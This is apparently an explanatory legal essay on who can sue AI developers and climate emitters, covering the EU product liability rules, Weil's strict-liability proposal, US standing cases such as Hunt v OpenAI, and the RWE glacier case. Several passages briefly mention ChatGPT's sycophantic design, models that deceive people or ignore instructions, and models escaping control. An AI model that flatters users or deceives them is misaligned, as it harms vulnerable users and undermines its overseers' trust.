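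A more convincing candidate is what private claimants call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". According to National Law Review, they argue that a system built to please and validate its users can be catastrophic for vulnerable people. This argument has the advantage of identifying a general tendency in the model instead of one bad answer. In April 2025, OpenAI admitted that an update to GPT-4o had made its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", and it restored an earlier version. The claimants could point to that version as a safer design, but they would have to show that it would have prevented their injuries.

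A court that weighs a product's risks against its benefits makes much the same calculation as under the Hand formula, so product liability may save the claimant less work than it seems to. The consumer expectations test avoids that calculation, but people may come to expect less of chatbots as they learn about their faults.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so claims about older models will usually fall under the old rules.

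The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
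- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

The court must also presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. In especially complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty despite disclosure may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The malfunction rule resembles Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction doctrine. European judges will have to decide whether "malfunction" covers a model that works as its developer intended but produces harmful output.

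The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data. Covering psychological harm would help people who say that a chatbot reinforced their delusions. But only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive after the July attack. The directive also excludes purely financial loss and damage to property or data used only for work.

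A company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. AI developers often publish evidence that their models deceive people or ignore instructions, so they may find it hard to argue that such behaviour was undiscoverable.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses, and individuals who have lost only money, must therefore rely mainly on each country's ordinary law.

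### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil's main argument is that nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still cause a disaster, and the victims would get nothing under negligence law.

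In the Hand formula example, an expected loss of $50 million a year remains even after the developer buys the safeguard. If no other reasonable precaution is available, negligence law leaves that loss with the public, while strict liability puts it on the developer, which then has a reason to invent a better safeguard or delay the model. Weil would add punitive damages to deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for.

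American courts usually decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous with the help of the American Law Institute's Restatement. The second edition lists six factors:

- a high degree of risk;
- the likelihood that any harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- whether the activity is a matter of common usage;
- whether the place is suitable for it;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

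The third edition reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

The potential size of the harm is easiest to show. According to Platkin and colleagues, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident. The probability of such harm is much more disputed.

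In 1990, a federal appeal court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because reasonable care in handling can prevent such leaks. Weil argues that AI is different because even the most careful developer cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely. This argument works well for a system that escapes control, but poorly for misuse. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care, so a court could find that the danger comes from the terrorist and not from AI development itself. Courts have mostly refused to impose strict liability on gun makers for similar reasons.

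Courts could decide the common usage question for either side. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. Developers could compare themselves to electricity companies, which are also few but supply something nearly everyone uses. Claimants would reply that the dangerous activity is building the most powerful models, not using them.

Ramakrishnan's point about benefits to the rest of society is also an objection to Weil's proposal. Suppose the model in the example earns $30 million a year in profit after the cost of the safeguard, and gives other people benefits worth $100 million. A developer that expected to pay $50 million in damages would withdraw the model, although its total benefit is much greater than the expected harm. Under negligence, the developer could keep selling it.

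This objection is weaker for models that have not been released. When a model escapes during training or internal tests, the public has received few of the benefits that Ramakrishnan wants courts to count, such as help for doctors and people learning to program. A court unwilling to impose strict liability for all of ChatGPT's output might still impose it when an unreleased model escapes and injures someone.

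## Who may sue

Florida and the four nonprofits all want a court to restrict how companies develop AI, but Florida has stronger standing. Standing is a person's or organisation's legal right to bring a particular claim. In the wheel example, the cyclist can sue the mechanic, but a neighbour who merely thinks the garage is dangerous usually cannot, even if the neighbour is right. Standing is a serious obstacle for AI safety claims because anyone who sues in time to prevent a disaster has not yet been harmed by it.

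### How US federal courts treat risk

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". Under the Supreme Court's reading of this limit, the claimant must have a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent, the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

A slow danger can pass this test. In *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state owned a lot of coastal land, and the rising sea had already begun to cover it. American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and five of the nine judges thought it enough that regulation would slow the damage a little. But they also said that a state deserved "special solicitude", and that Congress had given people a right to challenge this kind of refusal.

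The Court was stricter in *Clapper v Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared that the government would overhear their calls to clients and sources, and some had paid to travel and talk in person instead. The Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It said the claimants were guessing that the government would pick their contacts, rely on this law, get a judge's approval and succeed in recording the calls. It also held that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a danger they had not proved. Within months, Edward Snowden's leaks showed how extensive American surveillance was. People who fear what a developer does with its unreleased models would have a similar problem, because the company holds most of the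 evidence.

In a footnote to *Clapper*, the Court admitted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and it did so again in 2014. It has not said how large such a risk must be. In 2006 a federal appeal court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule gave each person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so it could expect a few of them to fall ill. Two years later the same court rejected Public Citizen's challenge to a standard for tyre-pressure warnings because the group, which is now suing AI developers, had not shown that its members faced a substantially greater risk of an accident.

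Who may sue also depends on the remedy sought. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false label had stayed in the company's files. The Court accepted that a risk of future harm can support a claim for an injunction if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial, but a risk that never materialises does not by itself support a claim for damages. It also held that Congress cannot turn a harmless breach of a statute into an injury just by allowing people to sue over it.

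*Juliana v United States* failed on the third part of the test. One of the 21 young claimants described repeatedly evacuating a coastal home because of floods, and another described leaving home because of water shortages. In 2020 the appeal court accepted that such injuries were concrete, and that there was enough evidence to argue at trial that federal policy had contributed to them. But two of the three judges thought that declaring that the government had violated the Constitution would not by itself reduce emissions, and that supervising a national plan to reduce them would require courts to judge for years whether the government was doing enough. The third judge dissented, comparing the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches. In March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

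A court could supervise an order for an AI developer to run a particular test much more easily than the national energy plan sought in *Juliana*. An order to halt all frontier development until it was safe would be more like that plan, because a judge would have to decide when the danger was low enough for work to resume.

### What happened to suits that tried to stop AI

The clearest ruling on a general AI safety claim came in a case brought by Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI regulation. Hunt explains in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to act. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He wanted the company to stop offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures, such as restoring an earlier promise to devote 20% of its computing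 power to safety research. His claims relied on public nuisance, product liability, negligence and a Hawaiian doctrine about natural resources.

OpenAI replied that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury. It also said that his complaints were policy issues that would require a court to weigh competing interests across society, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

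Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in September. She found the harms Hunt claimed speculative. He had written that professional jobs "could face" disruption and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture, and Otake emphasised the words "could" and "may" when she quoted him. She also found that the harms affected him no more than anyone else in Hawaii. Hunt argued that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart, but federal courts have long held that knowing a lot about a problem does not give someone a personal stake in it.

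Otake's other reason concerned redress. OpenAI argued that other companies could still offer similar systems in Hawaii if the court made an order against it, and she agreed that Hunt had not explained how the order would solve the problems he described. The same substitution argument helped Shell, but Otake applied it before seeing any evidence. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v EPA* to show that a partial remedy is enough. Otake answered that Massachusetts had relied on a right created by Congress and that Hunt had no such right.

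This part of Otake's reasoning seems weaker than the rest. If a chatbot were likely to injure Hunt personally, an order against its developer would remove that danger whatever other companies sold. The competitors matter only because he complained about AI in general. Otake also quoted only *Clapper*'s stricter wording, although Hunt's allegations seem unlikely to have met the "substantial risk" version either. The federal appeal court that covers Hawaii had already refused standing to a man who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth.

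Otake did not decide whether AI safety is too political for courts, and she let Hunt rewrite every claim except the one about natural resources. Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an injunction. The judge ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). The company repeated that possible future harms were not an injury and that an order against it alone would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

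Otake also quoted a ruling from California, *Cousart v OpenAI*, in which Judge Vince Chhabria told the claimants that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The case is weaker support than the quotation suggests, because Chhabria did not rule on standing. The claimants said that OpenAI and Microsoft had trained AI models on stolen personal data. According to *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (Brittain, 2024), Chhabria dismissed their complaint in May 2024 mainly because it was 204 pages long and contained so much irrelevant material that he could hardly assess the legal claims. He allowed them to file a shorter version.

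Another suit in a California court also combined privacy claims with fears of catastrophe. According to Ettinger's *OpenAI sued for kickstarting the robot apocalypse*, a Florida woman wanted OpenAI to halt its AI development because of dangers that included autonomous weapons, or "slaughterbots". Her lawyers asked for a halt to further commercial releases until OpenAI added measures to stop its products from surpassing human intelligence and compensated people whose data it had used. No court appears to have granted that request.

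Adding a privacy claim would not give a claimant standing to seek an order against developing superintelligence, because under *TransUnion* a claimant needs standing for each claim and each remedy. Someone whose data a company took may well have a personal injury, and that injury could support an order to delete the data.

Even a privacy injury must be concrete. In *Thele v Google*, users said that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant in their email without consent, and that it "could have" learned sensitive facts about them. A federal court in California held in July 2026 that this was not a concrete harm. Inside Class Actions concludes from the case that claimants must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do.

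### Citizen suits

Congress could help people like Hunt by passing a law that lets private citizens sue to enforce AI safety rules. Several American environmental laws already allow such suits. As Fortune (2026) explains, a citizen must notify the government before suing, and the government can stop the suit by pursuing the case properly itself. A citizen who wins can make the company comply with the law, and any fines go to the US Treasury.

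A citizen still needs an injury, but the Supreme Court has sometimes made one easy to show. In *Friends of the Earth v Laidlaw* (2000), a company had repeatedly released more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the river, but local people could sue because they had reasonably stopped swimming and fishing there. A similar AI law might help someone who lived near a laboratory or had stopped using a service because a developer was breaking the rules. It would be less useful to someone who was worried about the whole world and could not point to a particular place or service they had avoided.

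Citizen suits may not survive in their present form. In 2026 the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning group that has won several Supreme Court cases, began a constitutional challenge to them in Tennessee. Fortune reports that the challenge has gained federal support.

### State courts and attorneys general

State courts do not have to apply the federal test, because the constitutional limit on "cases" and "controversies" binds only federal courts. Each state sets its own rules, some of them much more generous. Hunt argued that Hawaii's Supreme Court recognises standing for experts who have long been involved in an issue. Otake replied that a federal court must apply the "stricter federal standing requirements" even to claims based on state law.

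Hunt might therefore have done better in a Hawaiian state court. OpenAI could probably have moved the case to a federal court because the two sides came from different states. But if a federal judge finds that the claimant in such a case has no federal standing, the judge must normally send the case back to the state court rather than dismiss it. A company can therefore use the federal test to end a suit only if the claimant chose a federal court. The US Supreme Court can review some state rulings on federal law, although whether it may do so at this stage is one of the questions in *Suncor v Boulder*.

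Most states also require a private person suing over a public nuisance to have suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public. If a company blocks a public road, someone who crashes into the barrier can sue, but someone who only has to drive further cannot. Hawaii relaxed this rule in 1982, but claimants there must still show some injury of their own.

The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco will test California's version of the rule on who may sue. Until 2004 anyone could sue under the state's unfair competition statute on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from small businesses over minor violations, and voters changed the law. A private claimant must now have lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

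A nonprofit can meet this condition by spending money. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer over a policy that discouraged referrals outside the insurer's network, because the association's staff had spent time advising doctors about it. The work must serve the organisation's existing mission and cannot be preparation for the lawsuit. A year later the US Supreme Court held that a group opposed to abortion could not obtain federal standing by spending money to campaign against a drug. A nonprofit that had diverted its staff from other work to deal with AI risks could therefore have standing in California's courts but not in federal court. Platkin and colleagues filed in state court. The defendants can still argue that the nonprofits chose to spend the money and that no AI company took anything from them.

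State attorneys general avoid most of these problems. The consumer-protection statutes that Florida and the eight other states rely on let them seek penalties and orders without proving that the state lost anything. They can sue over a public nuisance without showing a special injury because they represent the public. In federal court, a state can sue to protect its residents' health and well-being, and it can cite the special treatment that Massachusetts received. The Supreme Court has been less receptive to state suits recently, and in 2023 it rejected a challenge by Texas and Louisiana to federal immigration policy. But those states were trying to make the federal government arrest more people, which is very different from suing a private company.

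Matthew Platkin, the lawyer who filed the nonprofits' complaint, is a former attorney general of New Jersey, according to Bot Mutiny. If he still held that office, he could have sued the same companies under the state's consumer law without having to show that anyone had diverted staff or lost property.

An attorney general may choose not to sue, or may settle for money or weaker promises than campaigners would accept.

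Even the federal government has to meet the federal test for standing. In April 2025 it sued Hawaii to stop the state from bringing a climate case against oil companies. Hawaii sued the companies the next day. A judge dismissed the government's case in April 2026, in the same federal district where Hunt's complaint had been dismissed (*USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2026) explains that the United States lacked standing because its allegations that the oil companies' liability would harm it in future were only hypothetical.

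### Why the European Court heard an association and not its members

The European Convention on Human Rights lets people apply to the European Court only if they are victims of a violation. Nobody can apply simply to defend the public interest. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court set two conditions for an individual who complains about climate policy:

- the applicant must face a high level of exposure to the harmful effects of climate change, with significant consequences for that person;
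- there must be a pressing need to protect the applicant individually, because the state has taken no adequate measures to reduce the harm.

The Court called this threshold "especially high". The four women described how heatwaves made them ill, and one had asthma. None could show a critical medical condition that she could not manage with the protection available in Switzerland or by reasonable steps of her own, so none qualified as a victim.

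The Court heard their association under a different test. An association must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there. Its stated purpose must include defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and it must be genuinely qualified to represent them. Its members do not need to be victims. The Court reasoned that climate change is a common concern of humanity, that people often need an organisation to understand and challenge complex government decisions, and that future generations cannot sue. The British judge, Tim Eicke, dissented, objecting that the test allowed the public-interest claims the Court said it wanted to avoid.

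All three reasons could apply to an AI catastrophe. But the Naples ruling confines the exception to climate change, so an AI safety group would have to persuade the Court to make another exception.

Not all national courts share this preference for associations. In *Neubauer*, Germany's Constitutional Court heard the individual claimants, including some in Bangladesh and Nepal, but refused to hear two environmental associations. It reasoned that a law can affect someone personally even if it affects everyone else too, which contradicts the reasoning that defeated Hunt. According to Urgenda, a Belgian court decided in 2021 that an association and more than 58,000 individual co-claimants were all directly and personally at risk from climate change. The EU's own courts, by contrast, refused to hear ten families who challenged the EU's 2030 climate target. Under those courts' rules, a person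 can usually challenge an EU law only if it affects that person differently from everyone else, so residents who thought the AI Act too weak would probably fail as well.

### Dutch collective actions

Dutch rules on who may sue best suit people who want to prevent a widespread harm. Under article 3:305a of the civil code, a foundation or association can sue to protect the similar interests of other people, including people who have not joined it. In February 2026, Offlimits and another Dutch organisation used a collective claim to seek a ban on fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok (Offlimits, 2026).

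Parliament tightened the rules from January 2020. The organisation's constitution must cover the interests it wants to defend, and it must represent enough of the people concerned. It needs relevant expertise, enough money to run the case, a supervisory board and a way for those people to take part in decisions. Its founders and directors must not profit from the organisation. Before suing, it must try to negotiate a settlement. The claim must also have a close enough connection with the Netherlands, for example because most of the people it protects live there. A court can excuse an organisation from several of the governance rules if it sues for an idealistic purpose and does not seek damages.

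Shell's opponents sued under the older, looser rules, and the court still excluded some of them. It held that present and future residents of the Netherlands had similar enough interests for one claim, but that the world's population did not, because countries will experience climate change differently. It refused to hear ActionAid, a charity that works mainly in developing countries, because the charity did not sufficiently defend Dutch residents' interests. It also excluded more than 17,000 individual claimants because the collective claim already served their interests.

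The hypothetical foundation that wants a developer to test its next model for biological weapons knowledge could probably meet these conditions. An epidemic threatens all Dutch residents in much the same way, so the foundation would not need to identify the person most at risk. But a new foundation with few supporters and no record of work on AI might fail the test of representation. An established digital-rights group would be a safer claimant if its articles of association covered physical safety as well as privacy.

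### Four claimants compared

The table shows how four claimants harmed or threatened by AI would probably fare. A claim at the European Court would be against a state, and the others would be against a developer.

| Claimant | US federal court | US state court | European Court of Human Rights | Dutch courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured user | Yes | Yes | Yes, after trying national courts | Yes, alone or through a foundation |
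| Bystander hurt in a crime | Yes | Yes | Yes, after trying national courts | Yes, alone or through a foundation |
| City | Yes, for its own losses | Yes, often also for public nuisance | No | Yes, for interests in its care |
| Citizen who fears catastrophe | No | Rarely, except through an organisation | Almost certainly not | Only through a foundation |

Standing is seldom in dispute when an injured user sues, because the injury is concrete. If the user has died, close relatives or the estate can usually sue, as the Raine family has done.

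The bystander's standing is nearly as strong. The criminal's decision does not defeat standing if the developer's conduct plausibly contributed to that decision, because the injury need only be "fairly traceable" to the developer, which is a looser requirement than causation in tort. Madison Askins, whom the gunman wounded at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in federal court (Askins, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). Foreigners can sue as well. After a gunman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits against OpenAI in San Francisco's federal court. The firm alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged the gunman's account months before the shooting. These claimants' main difficulty is proving that OpenAI owed them a duty.

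Someone threatened by a particular user can sue before an attack happens. The woman with the alleged stalker got an order blocking his account within about a week of suing OpenAI. She alleged, according to Bloomberg Government, that he had recently left a mental health facility and would certainly use ChatGPT again to plan threats. She could name the user, the victim and the likely method, none of which Hunt could name.

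A city can sue over damage to its own property, such as a water system that criminals disabled with a model's help. Suing over a feared future attack would be harder, although having already paid to repair a known weakness would help the city's case. The European Court does not accept applications from public bodies, but French law allowed the town of Grande-Synthe to sue its government. According to Urgenda, the town, which lies below sea level, won an order in 2021 for the government to do more about climate change. France's highest administrative court heard the town because it was particularly exposed to flooding, but refused to hear its mayor as a private citizen, although he said that his own home was at risk. A claimant in an AI case would need to be similarly exposed, as a town beside a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses might be.

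It is close to impossible for a private citizen who fears a catastrophe to sue in US federal court. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by someone who is not a lawyer, asks whether it is already illegal to build a technology that could kill many people if it malfunctions, and finds that the bar for bringing such a case in the United States seems high. The citizen's best chance is to persuade a state attorney general in the United States or a foundation in the Netherlands to sue.

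## How courts trace climate damage to one emitter

A claimant with standing must still prove causation, and the but-for test does not suit climate change. Suppose a thousand households each empty a bucket of water into a pond, and the pond overflows into a cellar. The cellar would still have flooded if any one household had not emptied its bucket, so no household is a but-for cause, although together they caused the flood.

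Carbon dioxide raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it mixes in the atmosphere and nobody can trace one company's emissions to a particular flood. In 2016 a court in Essen dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the German energy company RWE largely for this reason, finding that the alleged danger to his house would have existed even if RWE had emitted nothing. An appeal court in Hamm disagreed with that reasoning in 2025, but the farmer lost again.

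### Substitutes for the but-for test

Judges dealt with harms that had several causes long before climate change. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease after years of breathing silica dust from two kinds of machine. His employer could have removed the dust from only one of them. The worker could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the avoidable dust, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because that dust had made a material (more than negligible) contribution to the disease. Every tonne of carbon dioxide similarly adds to warming. However, the employer had to pay for the whole disease, and few judges would make a company responsible for 0.4% of emissions pay for a whole flood.

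In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed damages to be divided by market share. Judith Sindell had developed tumours, which she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue several of them if together they had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. A company with 10% of the market would pay 10% of the damages in each case, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

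Many American courts have rejected market-share liability or confined it to products that are practically identical. Carbon dioxide meets that condition better than most products. Climate claimants also do not have to guess who was involved, since every emitter contributed.

Proportionate liability makes each defendant pay only for its share of the risk, and it does not depend on a market. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords applied it to employers whose workers had breathed asbestos in several jobs and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Some of the employers had gone out of business, so their former workers stood to lose part of their compensation, and within three months Parliament restored full liability for that disease. A climate claimant would also struggle to recover in full, because collecting the whole cost of a flood defence would mean suing hundreds of emitters.

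### From RWE's power stations to a house in Peru

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in the Andean city of Huaraz. The glacial lake Palcacocha lies about 25 kilometres away at an altitude of 4,560 metres. In 1941 its natural dam broke, and the flood killed several thousand people. The lake held just under 4 million cubic metres of water in 2003 and more than 17 million in 2009. The authorities siphoned it down to about 12 million, but by February 2016 it had risen to 17.4 million.

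Lliuya sued RWE in 2015, relying on property law instead of negligence. Section 1004 of the German civil code lets owners demand that someone who interferes with their property end the interference, and German courts also apply it to threatened interference. The owner does not have to prove carelessness. Neighbours use the section against tree roots and cigarette smoke.

RWE replied that it had permits for its power stations and supplied energy that the public needed. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), the appeal court, held that this was no defence, because a claim under section 1004 depends on whether the owner must tolerate the result, even if the activity that caused it is lawful. German permits could not oblige a man in Peru to accept the destruction of his house, and he had had no real chance to object to them. The court also held that the two sides did not have to be neighbours.

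Lliuya's account of the causes ran as follows:

1. RWE's power stations release carbon dioxide, which adds to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere.
2. Less heat escapes from the Earth, and temperatures rise, including in the Andes.
3. The glacier above Palcacocha melts faster and the lake fills, while rock and ice on the slopes become less stable.
4. A fall of rock or ice sends a wave over the lake's dams, or the dams break.
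5. Water and mud run down the valley and flood the house.

RWE objected that the climate is too complex to trace one flood to one emitter. It also named other possible causes, including El Niño, local soot and the dams themselves. The judges kept the but-for test but asked a narrower question than the Essen court had. They asked whether the danger would have existed in its present form without RWE's emissions. On Lliuya's account, it would have been smaller. By that reasoning, each household in the pond example is a cause of the flood at the depth it reached.

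RWE also cited a 1987 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had rejected a forest owner's claim over acid rain. The Hamm judges thought that case different because acid rain falls where the wind carries it, so the owner would have had to trace the pollution to particular chimneys. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. This mixing, which had helped to defeat Lliuya's claim in Essen, therefore supported it in Hamm.

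German law also requires that the harm was foreseeable and that the emitter's contribution was significant. The judges found that a large energy company could have foreseen global warming and its effects by the mid-1960s, citing Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide and a 1965 report to the US president. To decide whether RWE's contribution was significant, they compared it with those of other emitters. Lliuya put it at 0.38% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions since 1965, or just under 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions. In the study he relied on, RWE ranked 23rd among 81 large emitters, none of which reached 3.6%.

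The court also used this comparison to answer RWE's warning that everybody could sue everybody else. It noted that an average German emits 10.3 tonnes a year. RWE emitted about 164 million tonnes in 2013, roughly 16 million times as much.

### What 0.38% comes to in money

Lliuya originally wanted €17,000 from RWE towards flood defences, according to TerraDaily. He then put RWE's share of emissions at 0.47%, which implies a total cost of about €3.6 million:

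€17,000 ÷ 0.0047 ≈ €3.6 million

RWE would owe about €13,700 using the later figure of 0.38%, and less than €9,000 using 0.24%, its share of all carbon dioxide emissions.

Even these sums assume that RWE pays its percentage of the whole project, but by the end of the case Lliuya was asking for a percentage of whatever part of the cost fell on him. RWE pointed out that Huaraz has about 50,000 inhabitants. If they divided €3.6 million equally, each would pay €72, and RWE would owe Lliuya about 27 cents. The judges did not dismiss the claim as trivial, because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

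### Why Lliuya lost

Two judges visited Huaraz with court-appointed experts in May 2022. The experts put the chance of a flood reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years at 1%, or about one flood in 3,000 years. They also concluded that the water would be at most 20 centimetres deep and would not damage the structure, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Lliuya's own expert said the court's experts had not allowed enough for thawing permafrost, which weakens the rock above the lake, and put the chance at 10% or even 20%.

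On 28 May 2025 the judges accepted the 1% estimate and dismissed the claim. Section 1004 requires a concrete threat, and they treated 30 years as the longest period they could consider for this house. German courts use a once-in-a-century flood as the standard when they decide what public authorities must do to protect residents. The Hamm court refused to apply that standard because an authority has a general duty to prevent danger, whereas Lliuya was suing a private company over a specific threat to his property.

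The court never tested most of the claimant's evidence about causes. It first assumed that his account was true to see whether it would support a claim, and then heard experts on the flood risk. When the claim failed on flood risk, the court had no need to examine the rest. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) notes that the judges did not assess climate attribution science. A future claimant would still have to prove that RWE's emissions had helped to melt a particular glacier.

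The court nevertheless accepted in principle that if an emitter helps to create a concrete threat to someone's property, it may have to help prevent the damage, even on another continent. If the emitter firmly refuses, a court can declare, before anyone has spent money on protection, that it must pay its share of the cost. Germanwatch, the environmental group that supported Lliuya, announced the result under the title *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025). RWE emphasised Lliuya's defeat in its own statement, *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025), and warned that such liability would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

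Other German courts do not have to follow the Hamm court's view. The Bundestag briefing *Klimaklage gegen RWE* suggests that the judgment could encourage more claims, and reports that Lliuya's lawyer was considering one for a neighbour. If such a claim succeeded, the Federal Court of Justice would probably have to decide whether the Hamm court was right.

### From emissions to warming, and from warming to damage

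Attribution scientists divide the problem into two steps. The first is to estimate how much warming one company's emissions caused. They run a climate model with all the world's past emissions, then run it again without that company's. The difference between the two results is the company's contribution.

In the second step, scientists estimate how much warming has changed a hazard, such as a heatwave or a flood, and how much harm that change has caused. Lliuya relied on a 2021 study by Stuart-Smith and colleagues. He said it attributed about 95% of the warming around Huaraz to human activity, and most of the glacier's retreat to that warming. RWE answered that the study did not account for the dams at the lake or show that anything was likely to fall into the lake.

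A common measure for the second step is the fraction of attributable risk:

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P0/P1

The fraction of an event's risk due to a contribution is 1 − P0/P1, where P0 is the chance of the event without the contribution and P1 is the chance with it. Suppose a town had a 2% chance of a serious flood each year before the climate warmed and has a 3% chance now. The fraction is 1 − 2/3, or one third, so warming accounts for one in three such floods.

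In most civil cases, a claimant must show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. If a judge applies that test to the fraction, it must be more than one half, which means the contribution must more than double the risk. The town's risk would have to rise from 2% to more than 4%.

A court can sometimes find that human-caused warming as a whole probably caused a disaster, but it can almost never find this of a single company's emissions. Suppose warming has tripled the chance of a flood, so that two thirds of the risk is attributable to warming. If one company caused 0.38% of that warming, and the risk rose in proportion to the warming, about 0.25% of the risk is attributable to the company. A court could make the company pay 0.25% of the damage, but could not find that it had probably caused the flood.

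The result is also lower than 0.38%, because some of the risk existed before the climate warmed. RWE made a similar point when Lliuya asked, as a fallback, that it permanently remove its percentage of the water in Lake Palcacocha. RWE replied that any percentage should apply only to the water that human-caused melting had added.

### The damage traced to single companies

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, *Nature*, April 2025) attempts both steps for individual fossil fuel producers. It estimates how much income the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because of extreme heat caused by 111 of these producers. It does not use the fraction of attributable risk, because the harm a heatwave does often depends on how hot it gets as well as on how likely it was.

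The researchers first ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times, with and without each company's carbon dioxide and methane emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel. They estimated that Chevron caused about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming the world had experienced by 2020. They then used results from larger climate models to estimate how much each company had raised the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region.

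Finally, they estimated the economic losses caused by the heat, using earlier research on how hot days affect growth. In tropical regions, growth falls by more than one percentage point for each extra degree on those five days. The effect in temperate regions is modest. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times to show how uncertain the estimate was.

| Producer | Estimated losses, 1991–2020 (trillions of 2020 US dollars) | 90% range |
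|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 producers | 28 | 12–49 |

Callahan and Mankin conclude that science is no longer an obstacle to climate liability claims. Their method gives a kind of but-for answer by comparing the actual world with one in which a company emitted nothing. It works best for losses that a court can divide. If a region lost $100 million to extreme heat and would have lost $99 million without Chevron's emissions, Chevron caused $1 million of the loss. But if a heatwave killed someone, the model could show only that the heat would have been slightly less intense without those emissions, and the person might have died anyway.

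The comparison also leaves the rest of the oil trade unchanged, so it assumes that no competitor would have sold more oil if Chevron had sold none. Shell's substitution argument depends on competitors making up for lost sales.

### The disputed choices

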